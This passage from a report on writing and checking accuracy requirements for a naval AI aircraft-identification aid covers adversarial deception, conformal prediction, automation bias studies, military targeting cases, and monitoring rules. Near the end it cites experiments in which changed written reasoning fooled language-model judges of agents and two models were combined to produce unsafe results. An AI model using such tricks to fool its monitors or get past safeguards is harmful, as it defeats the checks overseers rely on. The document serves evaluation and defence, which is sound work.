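How far this applies to a ship is debatable. The Go attackers played a huge number of practice games against a copy of the program they were targeting, while an enemy air force may get a few dozen attempts and may not learn how the aid labelled its aircraft. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against a program it had not trained on, so it is worth keeping copies of an aid out of enemy hands. But human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs, so people can reuse an attack strategy even when the attacking software works poorly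 against other programs. An air force can also change its routes, formations, emissions and aircraft, which gives it more ways to search for a weakness than a Go attacker has with legal moves on a small board.

### What can be guaranteed

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, can offer a guarantee about accuracy if the aid may give more than one answer. It replaces a single label with a set of possible labels and controls how often the set contains the correct one.

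Suppose the ship's aid gives each aircraft a probability of being an airliner, a friendly military aircraft or a hostile one. The navy takes 99 past tracks of known identity that the aid did not train on. It scores each track as 1 minus the probability the aid gave to the correct label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The navy sorts the scores and finds that the 95th smallest is 0.80. From then on, the aid reports every label with a probability of at least 0.20, which corresponds to a score of 0.80 or less.

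If the aid gives a new aircraft a 97% chance of being an airliner, the set contains only "airliner". If it gives 70% to airliner, 25% to hostile and 5% to friendly, the set is "airliner or hostile", and the officer knows to rule one of them out.

If the new track is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 tracks is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the truth. This holds even if the aid is poor or its probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor aid produces larger sets.

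The 95% is an average over all tracks and over the possible choices of the 99 old ones, not a guarantee for each kind of aircraft. The sets could leave out "hostile" every time an aircraft is hostile and still contain the truth for 95% of tracks. The navy can prevent this by calibrating on hostile aircraft separately. With 19 of them, the set would include "hostile" whenever the aid gives it a probability at least as high as the lowest it gave for any of the 19. A twentieth hostile aircraft has only a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower than all 19 and being left out. But if the lowest probability was 3%, "hostile" would appear in the set for every aircraft with at least a 3% probability of being hostile, and the crew might see it very often.

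Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new tracks are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. An opponent who adapts also breaks it. If the sets contain the truth for only 10% of tracks in some slice and the opponent steers 30% of all tracks there, coverage falls from 95% to 69.5%, just as accuracy did.

In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published an adaptive version that does not need exchangeability. It adjusts the permitted error rate, α, after each case:

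new α = α + γ × (0.05 − miss)

Here *miss* is 1 if the last set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. If α starts at 0.05 and γ is 0.05, a miss cuts α to 0.0025. With 99 past tracks, the aid can meet that limit only by listing all three labels. Each success then raises α by 0.0025, so the sets gradually shrink, and α returns to 0.05 after 19 successes. That makes one miss in 20 cases, which keeps the average miss rate at 5%.

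The average holds for any sequence of cases, including one that an opponent has designed. If α falls below zero, the aid lists every label and cannot miss. If it rises above one, the aid lists none and must miss. These limits keep α from drifting far, and with the values above they imply that:

difference between the share of misses and 5% ≤ 20 / number of cases

Over the ship's 10,000 tracks a month, the sets contain the truth between 94.8% and 95.2% of the time, whatever the opponent does. Over 100 tracks, the limit allows that rate to fall 20 percentage points below 95%, which means up to 25 misses.

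This result is remarkable, but it helps the officer less than it seems to. The method meets its average by widening the sets, and a set such as "airliner, friendly or hostile" counts as correct even though it doesn't help the officer decide. The method also allows about 500 misses a month, and they could fall on any track. Because each correct set makes later sets slightly narrower, an opponent who understood the method could fly harmlessly for a while and then attack. The method also needs each track's true identity soon afterwards, but a ship at war may never be able to identify an aircraft that turned away.

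A supplier can guarantee 95% accuracy on average if conditions stay stable. It can also guarantee 95% over the long run under any conditions, but only if the prediction sets are allowed to become too wide to be useful. Both guarantees are averages over many cases, so neither covers a single case, such as the aircraft now on the screen.

### People are surprised too

Surprise may be a reason not to trust decision aids in war at all. *Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI* (Nagy, 2022) takes it as given that war is full of surprises, and that battle decision aids have failed catastrophically on information outside the bounds they were built for. Nagy, an engineer at a US Navy weapons centre, draws on a study by Mark Cancian, who concluded that surprise in war is inevitable. The kinds of surprise he lists include familiar weapons used in new ways, such as Azerbaijan's armed drones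 in its 2020 war with Armenia, and the unexpected failure of one's own methods.

People were making the decisions when these surprises happened. Nagy's list includes China's entry into the Korean War, the Tet offensive in Vietnam and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, adds that stress, uncertainty and pressure from superiors make human decisions less reliable, especially when time is short. A fair test therefore compares the aid under attack with officers who are under the same attack and have the same few seconds to decide, rather than with officers who have time to think or with a perfect judge.

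Comparing the aid with unaided officers is the right method, but the result depends on how often the opponent uses deception. Suppose the aid normally catches 95% of hostile aircraft and unaided officers catch 85%. Against aircraft that use a deception designed for the aid, the aid catches 10% and the officers 60%. The aid catches more overall if the opponent uses the deception on fewer than one in six hostile aircraft. If the opponent uses it on 30%, the officers catch 77.5% overall and the aid 69.5%.

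The Go results suggest that numbers of this kind are plausible. Tseng and colleagues found that none of the defended programs was as robust as a human player, and that novices can easily learn to avoid the trap. A person who loses this way can usually see what went wrong and play differently in the next game, but KataGo's network is fixed, so it would repeat the mistake until its developers retrained it. An opponent who deceives one copy of an aid can also use the same method against every ship that carries it.

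People also do worse on some kinds of cases, and an opponent who knows which ones will exploit them. An officer who has watched the same harmless patrol every morning for a month may ignore it on the day it attacks, while an aid that treats each track separately would not grow used to it. The navy could measure both effects in exercises by having the opposing team try to deceive officers without the aid, the aid alone, and officers using the aid. The team would need time to study each target, because without a chance to adapt it would test little more than ordinary distribution shift.

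Nagy recommends a similar approach, in which an aid learns from repeated war games with human players on both sides and then from trials of real equipment. He says the training data should accurately reflect the conditions of use. That will reduce the number of surprises, but if surprise is unbounded, as he says, no collection of war games can cover it. A correct forecast would not always be enough either. Nagy cites Cancian's finding that people predicted the attack on Pearl Harbor, but American leaders did not trust the predictions because such an attack seemed implausible.

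## How people rely on a system with a stated accuracy

The accuracy of people using a 95% accurate aid may be higher or lower than 95%, because they may catch a wrong output before it does harm or fail to act on a correct one.

### From the aid's accuracy to the decision's

Write *a* for the aid's accuracy, *u* for the share of correct advice that leads to a correct decision, and *c* for the share of wrong advice that the person catches and replaces with a correct decision. The accuracy of the decisions, called joint accuracy here, is:

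joint accuracy = a × u + (1 − a) × c

Suppose the ship's officer follows all the correct advice from a 95% accurate aid and catches 80% of its errors. Joint accuracy is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 99%. If the officer catches only 20% of the errors, it is 96%. In practice, an officer who looks for errors will also reject some good advice:

| Correct advice followed | Joint accuracy if the officer catches 80% of errors | If the officer catches 20% |
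|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| 98% | 97.1% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 86.5% |

An officer who follows 98% of the good advice and catches 20% of the errors makes 590 wrong decisions a month, compared with 500 for one who always follows the aid. Correct advice from a 95% accurate aid is 19 times as common as wrong advice, so an officer who rejects 2% of the correct advice has to catch more than 38% of the errors to do better than always following the aid. Improving on the aid by overruling it gets harder as the aid becomes more accurate. With a 99% accurate aid, rejecting 1% of the good advice would cancel the benefit of catching 99% of the errors.

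The same formula works for hostile aircraft alone, with sensitivity in place of accuracy. Suppose the aid flags 95% of them, the officer acts on 90% of those warnings, and the officer also finds 20% of the aircraft that the aid misses. Together they catch 86.5%. If officers without an aid catch 85%, as in the earlier comparison, an aid with 95% sensitivity adds only 1.5 percentage points.

### Automation bias

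Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alarm.

Stein (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference paper on nuclear regulation, that a 95% accurate aid may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. The ship's crew would learn this quickly. If their aid had 95% sensitivity and specificity, an officer who rechecked every track it did not flag would find one miss in about 1,900 checks. The officer could come to trust the aid when it gave no warning and, because most of its warnings would be false, to ignore it when it did. Both habits would let hostile aircraft through.

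Greater accuracy can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

The most controlled evidence comes from medicine. In the studies Stein reviews, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing automated advice. In one large experiment, an accurate model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could have been due to chance.

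If an aid affected clinicians as the accurate model did in 95% of cases and as the biased model did in the other 5%, they would still gain about two to four points on average. A hospital that measured only the average would consider the aid a success, even though clinicians would misdiagnose some patients they would have diagnosed correctly without it.

Experts are less prone to automation bias than novices but not immune, and their predictions of their own behavior are unreliable. In one series of cockpit simulations, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying that they would not.

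### Nurses and misleading predictions

In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, Ohio State University engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested how people respond to good and bad predictions. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

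Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw a predicted probability of an emergency, annotations highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases when they had the most accurate predictions, and 96% to 120% worse when they had the most misleading ones. A 100% drop means their ratings no longer separated the two groups, and a larger drop means they were more concerned about the non-emergency patients than the emergency ones.

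Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, a solid red bar on the screen, overwhelmed everything else.

The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants found easy without it, and its misleading predictions led them to misjudge these patients too. The advice changes how people interpret the evidence, so a buyer cannot estimate *c*, the share of errors people catch, from how well they perform alone.

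Nearly all the participants were students, and they rated their concern instead of treating anyone. The largest effects also come from the best and worst predictions, so they do not show how often a hospital would face either. The researchers' proposed remedy applies however often those predictions occur. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), they say evaluations should at least test people and AI together and include cases where the AI performs badly as well as cases where it performs well.

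### What people do with a stated accuracy

A supplier's accuracy figure can change how much people rely on an aid even when its advice stays the same. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. Some people were told nothing about the model's accuracy, and others were told it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were correct.

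He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) report in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that people relied on the model more when its stated accuracy was higher. People who received no accuracy figure agreed with the model in about 75% of their final decisions. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference, while stating 90% or 95% raised agreement to about 80%.

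The stated accuracy figures were all true. Yin and colleagues built four models, measured their accuracy on 500 cases, and then used 40 other cases on which all four made identical predictions. The accurate test results still led people to trust some predictions more than others that were equally good.

Halfway through, participants learned how accurate they and the model had been so far, and the stated figure then mattered less. In a second experiment, the stated figure had almost no effect on people who had seen the model get only 55% right, but it still affected people who had seen the model get everything right. The ship's officer may never learn what many of the aircraft were, so the supplier's figure could keep influencing the officer for a long time.

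He et al. regard 80% agreement with a 95% accurate system as too low. But aiming for 95% agreement would be a mistake. If the officer cannot tell which outputs are wrong, the best policy is to accept them all and be right 95% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, rejecting a random 5% would lower that to 90.5%, and rejecting a random 20% would lower it to 77%. Disagreeing helps only when the officer has evidence about the particular case. The agreement rate therefore does not show whether people rely on an aid sensibly. To judge that, a buyer needs to know how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

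One possible cause of low agreement is that people do not understand percentages. Gaole He and colleagues tested this with 281 people who made loan predictions with a 75% accurate system. Some of them read an analogy that explained the figure. The analogies did not make people rely on the system more appropriately, and a second study with 248 people gave the same result. The researchers suspect that people overrate their own skill at the task.

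*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that participants lost a lot of accuracy by rejecting an AI's advice. They got 37.0% of answers right alone and 49.8% after seeing the answers of an AI that they knew had been about 76% accurate in the past. If the AI had performed as usual, they would have scored close to 76% by adopting all its answers. Adding explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

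In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people with low trust rejected more good advice, and people with high trust accepted more bad advice. If a higher stated accuracy raises trust, it may lead people to reject good advice less often but accept bad advice more often.

To reduce both, people need information that helps them tell good outputs from bad ones. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that displaying the AI's confidence in each case made people follow correct advice more and wrong advice less. He et al. cite mixed results from earlier studies, including one in which confidence scores did not make people more accurate. The scores also have to be well calibrated, unlike those of the Air Force targeting program, which reported high confidence even when it was wrong.

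### What officers say they trust

Military officers' trust in AI depends on more than accuracy. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read about hypothetical AI systems used in a large war and rated how much they trusted each system. Nine features of the systems varied at random, so Lushenko could estimate how each feature affected trust.

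In the survey, officers' average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with the lowest. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The highest level of civilian casualties reduced trust to 0.47. In the statistical model, that level lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest level, almost three times the 0.11 gained from the highest precision. Officers also trusted AI more when international rules governed it.

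One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems that had no human to hold accountable. This is one person's preference, not a military standard. The phrase also combines two measures, since "precision" in machine learning usually means predictive value.

The survey measured trust in imaginary systems, so it does not show how the officers would respond to a recommendation on a screen.

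### Cadets and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues measured behaviour more directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did an aircraft identification exercise. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. All of them had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which could be wrong, from an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst. They could keep or change their answer.

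The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to identify the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include many rounds in which the advice was correct and this error was therefore impossible. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill in the practice rounds.

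Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust. The analysis covers 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is about the number expected if it included every easy round with AI advice. If it did, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep their answers for reasons other than distrust, such as confidence in their first judgement.

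The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). The public made almost no distinction. Trusting a well-tested system more is generally sensible, but it could not help the cadets because the experimenters had made both kinds of adviser equally likely to be wrong.

### An accurate alert that changed little

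A person who ignores an accurate alert gets no benefit from it. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency call centre. When a patient's heart has stopped, the dispatcher has to recognise it quickly and tell the caller how to give chest compressions. The researchers' model analysed calls and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second.

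Across 169,049 calls, the model identified 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. Whenever the model flagged a call, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Among flagged calls that proved to be arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 with the alert and 90.5% of 336 without it. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alert appeared about 20 seconds before they recognised it.

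The difference of 2.6 percentage points could be chance, since the counts are consistent with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. The trial therefore does not prove that the alerts were useless. The researchers had planned the trial's size around a difference of ten points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points.

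Dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical, because only 17.8% of the alerts were true. If they had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with a full emergency response, or about 28 for each extra arrest. This would have increased the number of ambulances sent by 2.7%. The call centre's managers could have decided in advance whether that was worthwhile, but the instructions let dispatchers ignore alerts, so they had to make that judgement during the call.

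### Accuracy and speed as justifications in war

To show that a decision aid caused a wrongful attack, an investigator would have to establish that its output was wrong, that people relied on it, and that they would otherwise have decided differently. Evidence that an attack used AI and killed the wrong people is not enough to establish all three.

In the 2003 Iraq War, crews operating the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. There is fairly strong evidence that the crews relied too heavily on the system. As Stein reports, it had classified the friendly aircraft as threats, and a later analysis named unwarranted trust in those classifications as a primary contributing factor. The analysis attributed this trust more to development, training and organisational culture than to individual mistakes. Training had put too little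 emphasis on independently verifying the classifications, which was also difficult to do in the circumstances. It is harder to establish what the crews would have done without the classifications.

The claims about Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza, are much more disputed. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding that the system had identified about 90% of them correctly. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

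The 90% is a predictive value, because the sample consisted of people the system had already marked. If it applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 were not militants. Checking a person's sex could reveal an error only if the person was a woman, so it would catch almost none of the men marked by mistake. Twenty seconds is four times the minimum review time ARI proposes, but a longer review helps only if the reviewer examines evidence that could show the machine is wrong.

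The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, consider it likely that the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. They do describe Lavender as a system that Israel used to generate targeting recommendations, so its use in the war is well supported, but the 90% figure and the 20-second reviews remain allegations. Even if both are true, they do not show that Lavender caused any particular civilian's death.

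In the 2026 war with Iran, the dispute is more about speed. US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively, and Kahn and colleagues call AI decision support a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Central Command's Admiral Cooper said that people would always make the final decision to shoot. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Both statements can be true, because an officer can approve every strike without catching any of the errors.

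A deadly strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, has become part of this dispute. The speed of the campaign and the use of Maven do not establish that AI chose the school or misidentified it, because outdated intelligence or human error could have led to the same strike. To settle the question, investigators would need records of what the software displayed, what the reviewers checked and what other information they had.

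### Rejecting good advice, and what training can do

People can also cause a disaster by disregarding a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A policy that only encouraged crews to doubt their machines could make such errors more common.

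Kahn and colleagues note that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. This may help explain why international guidance on military AI warns about automation bias and pays less attention to people rejecting good advice.

Training seems to reduce automation bias, although the West Point experiment is weak evidence for this. The cadets had military training, but they had also done better than the public in the practice rounds, knew more about AI, and took part three years later. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Their experiment also did not show that the cadets were less likely to reject good advice.

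More direct evidence comes from aviation. Stein reports that training reduces automation bias most when operators experience deliberate failures of the automation, instead of only hearing that failures are possible. Such training does not remove the bias. For the ship, instructors could insert wrong labels into recorded tracks and measure how many the officers catch. They would also need to include plenty of correct labels and count how many the officers reject, since training that made officers suspicious of everything could lower joint accuracy.

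In experiments that Stein cites, people who felt personally responsible for their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Merely following procedures did not have the same effect. Adding a second person may not help much, because teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

Training can also improve people's decisions without an aid. *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* cites a study by Hardeland and colleagues in which emergency dispatchers received teaching, simulations and feedback on their calls. The share of cardiac arrests they recognised rose from 89% to 95%, and the share they recognised late fell from 21% to 6%. The gain in recognition was larger than the 2.6 points in the Copenhagen trial, though the two studies covered different dispatchers and calls.

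## Writing the requirement and checking it in service

Officers' training and habits affect how many hostile aircraft get past the ship, so a requirement has to cover the crew as well as the software. It should also specify what the officer does if no answer comes. "95% accurate within five seconds" leaves out both the crew and what to do without an answer.

### The requirement for the ship

The navy could replace that phrase with the requirement below. The levels are illustrative, and a navy that weighed the errors differently would choose different ones.

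| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The aid warns the officer on watch about listed types of hostile aircraft, in listed waters, using the ship's present radar. The crew may not fire on a warning alone. |
| Sensitivity | At least 95%, shown with 95% confidence: no more than 10 misses on 336 hostile tracks |
| False alarms | No more than 300 a month in normal traffic: no more than 47 on 2,000 harmless tracks |
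| Slices | Sensitivity of at least 85% for helicopters, drones, low-flying aircraft and aircraft in heavy rain: no more than 2 misses on 40 hostile tracks of each kind |
| Latency | 99.9% of answers within 10 seconds of the radar forming a track, even when 40 tracks appear within a minute |
| Late or uncertain answers | The screen shows "no recommendation" within 10 seconds, on no more than 200 harmless tracks a month. On a hostile track, a late warning or no recommendation counts as a miss. |
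| Deception | The aid catches at least 70 of 100 hostile approaches by a team that has practised against a copy of it for four weeks |
| Officer and aid together | Officers with the aid catch at least 92% of hostile aircraft, and mistake no more harmless aircraft for hostile ones than officers without it |

The intended use comes first because test results apply only to conditions like those in the test. CSET likewise advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision aid. The ban on firing is there because an aid that barely met the limits would give 95 true warnings and 300 false ones a month, so 24% of its warnings would be true.

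The requirement uses sensitivity instead of accuracy because hostile aircraft are rare. The confidence bound guards against a poor aid passing by luck, and allowing ten misses makes a good aid less likely to fail by chance.

The false-alarm limit is a monthly count because that is what the crew has to deal with, about ten a day. An aid exactly at the limit would average 61 false alarms on 2,000 harmless tracks. The pass mark is 47 so that such an aid has less than a 5% chance of passing.

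The floors are meant to catch failures in individual slices that a good overall score could hide. They are lower than the overall level because hostile tracks of each kind are scarce. Testers should collect these 160 tracks separately, since adding them to the other 336 would give difficult cases too much weight.

The ten-second limit comes from the time budget in the missile example. The clock starts when the radar forms a track, so time spent waiting in a queue counts. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of answers are on time would take 2,995 answers in a row without a late one. This test is easy to run because nobody needs to know what the aircraft were. The surge of 40 tracks matters because late answers tend to cluster.

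An officer will take silence to mean that an aircraft is harmless, so the aid has to show when it has no answer. The officer then follows the ship's ordinary procedure for an unidentified aircraft. Hostile tracks without a recommendation count as misses, because otherwise a supplier could raise the aid's measured sensitivity by having it give no answer on the hard ones.

The deception clause has no confidence bound because the opposing team chooses its approaches, so they are not a random sample. A score of 70 describes how the aid did against that team after four weeks of practice, and a better team might deceive it more often. The navy should repeat the exercise with new people.

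The last clause requires comparing the same task with and without AI, which CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* calls an uplift study. In the earlier example, unaided officers catch 85%. If the aid has 95% sensitivity and officers find a fifth of the aircraft it misses, they must act on about 96% of its correct warnings to reach 92%. A supplier might fairly object that it does not control how the navy trains its crews, so the navy could make this clause a condition for putting the aid into service but not for payment.

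### Joining the evidence to the claim

Passing these tests would show how the aid performed on particular tracks on particular days, but the navy still needs a reason to believe that the results apply at sea. An assurance case sets out that reason. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from observing the system, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims.

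For the ship, one claim is that the aid catches at least 95% of listed hostile aircraft in listed waters. The evidence might be seven misses on 336 tracks. The argument is that the tracks came from the kind of radar the ship uses, in the same waters, that the supplier had never seen them, and that the ship carries the software version that was tested. If the navy then fits a different kind of radar, the test result is still true, but the first part of the argument no longer holds.

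Richard and colleagues think this joining argument is the weak point for AI agents, which are models with memory and software tools that let them pursue a goal over many steps. The question became urgent in June 2026, when the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project in which agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" of the project.

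The researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found eight assumptions behind the practices and argue that agents weaken all of them:

| Assumption | How an agent can break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two reassignments of units look alike, but one leaves the main force unprotected an hour before it attacks |
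| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| The system's connections stay fixed | An ally's system joins the network after certification |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | Small early differences build up, and two staffs with the same problem get different plans |
| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | The agent remembers its own inferences and passes them to the next watch as if they were observations |
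| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and nobody can tell from the output whether it has adapted to new intelligence or misread the commander |
| Parts that work alone also work together | Plans for supply, strikes and reconnaissance are each valid but assume different positions for the same forces |
| A person can supervise the system | The agent proposes changes faster than officers can review them |

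Richard and colleagues think that mature test methods could support several narrow claims about an agent, but the review does not support a broad one such as "the agent gives sound advice". A navy could claim that an agent is fit for one limited role, such as ranking aircraft for an officer's attention. After checking which sensors the agent consulted, it could claim that the steps behind a recommendation were acceptable, as well as the result. It could also have separate software block certain actions, such as pointing a weapon without an officer's approval, and claim only that the block works. It could run the agent many times on the same recorded hour and state how much the rankings vary.

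Some of the methods are far from mature. Testers often use a language model to judge an agent's record of its work, but in one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing the agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Testing components separately can also miss risks that arise when they are combined. In another experiment, two models each complied with fewer than 3% of a malicious user's requests when attacked alone, but the user got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining them.

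Classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps identified in the review, and the researchers inferred the weaknesses from written descriptions without testing any fielded agent. They identify the problem of human supervision but largely leave its solution to future work. They also exclude narrow systems such as the ship's aid, which gives one label per track and has no memory. Most of the eight assumptions are reasonable for that aid as long as its software stays fixed. If the supplier later lets the aid choose its own sensors or remember earlier watches, the navy can no longer rely on the same tests.

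To deal with the remaining uncertainty, they propose that evidence should have expiry conditions and a named owner, so that someone has to keep renewing the approval to use a system. On the ship, the test results might expire after a year, or sooner if the software, the radar or the operating area changes. The owner would then have to order new tests or withdraw the approval.

### Noticing a decline

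An expiry date will not catch a decline that starts the week after the test. For that the navy needs monitoring, which means continuing to score the aid on real cases. The number of cases needed to detect a fall from 95% to 90% is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 150

The 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alert at about 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The ship sees 150 tracks in about 11 hours, but for sensitivity all 150 must be hostile:

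| Sensitivity falls from 95% to | Hostile tracks needed | Time at 100 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 383 | Nearly four months |
| 90% | 150 | About six weeks |
| 85% | 44 | About two weeks |

In those six weeks the aid would miss about 15 hostile aircraft instead of seven or eight, but overall accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. Checking a single slice, such as helicopters, takes far longer. If 5% of hostile aircraft are helicopters, the ship needs two and a half years to meet 150 of them.

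Misses come in whole numbers, so the navy cannot set a trigger that gives exactly a 5% chance of a false alert and an 80% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy to 90%. Investigating after 13 or more misses in 150 gives chances of 4% and 75%, while investigating after 12 or more gives 7% and 83%. With a trigger of 13 and eight checks a year, an aid that has not declined has about a 27% chance of setting off at least one investigation in a year.

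These times assume that the crew soon learns what each aircraft was. If it learns the identity of only half the hostile ones, six weeks become three months. The missing half may also differ from the rest. Suppose the aid warned about 90 of 95 aircraft that proved hostile, but investigators could not identify another 20 that it had not warned about. Its sensitivity was 95% if all 20 were harmless and 78% if all were hostile. A monitoring report should give that range along with the number of unidentified aircraft.

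The crew can monitor some useful signs without knowing outcomes. An aid at the limits of the requirement gives about 13 warnings a day, so a rise to 30 would mean either the traffic or the aid had changed. The crew can also track response times and how often officers overrule the aid, with their reasons. A technician can feed recorded hostile tracks to a copy of the aid every week. This would reveal a software fault quickly but not a new enemy tactic, because the recordings are old.

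For agents with memory, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy in the state that testers approved, and giving the copy and the agent in service the same sample of live inputs. If their answers increasingly differ, accumulated memory may be the cause, but the comparison cannot show which version is right.

Monitoring is not routine, even where policy encourages it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest.

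### Updates

Test results from the old software version can't be assumed to apply to a new one. The navy can quickly recover much of the lost assurance by replaying stored tracks through both versions and comparing their answers for each track. It can then run the new version in the background for a month, recording its answers without showing them to the officer. The ship should keep the old version so that it can switch back.

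Requiring a full retest after every small correction would discourage suppliers from making them. Richard and colleagues point to a compromise from medicine, in which a regulator approves a limited range of changes in advance. The navy might require only a short test when the supplier fixes the display or speeds up the software, but the full test for any change to the model.

### When to stop using the aid

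The navy should write its rules for suspending the aid before anyone has a reason to argue about them. These would suit the requirement above:

- **Investigate** after 13 or more misses in a block of 150 known hostile tracks.
- **Suspend the aid** after eight or more misses in a block of 50.
- **Suspend it for one slice** after three misses on ten hostile tracks of that kind.
- **Suspend it at once** if the ship leaves the listed waters, if its radar changes, or if an opponent finds a deception that works repeatedly.

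An aid that still had 95% sensitivity would miss at least eight of 50 positive cases about 0.3% of the time, while one whose sensitivity had fallen to 80% would do so 81% of the time.

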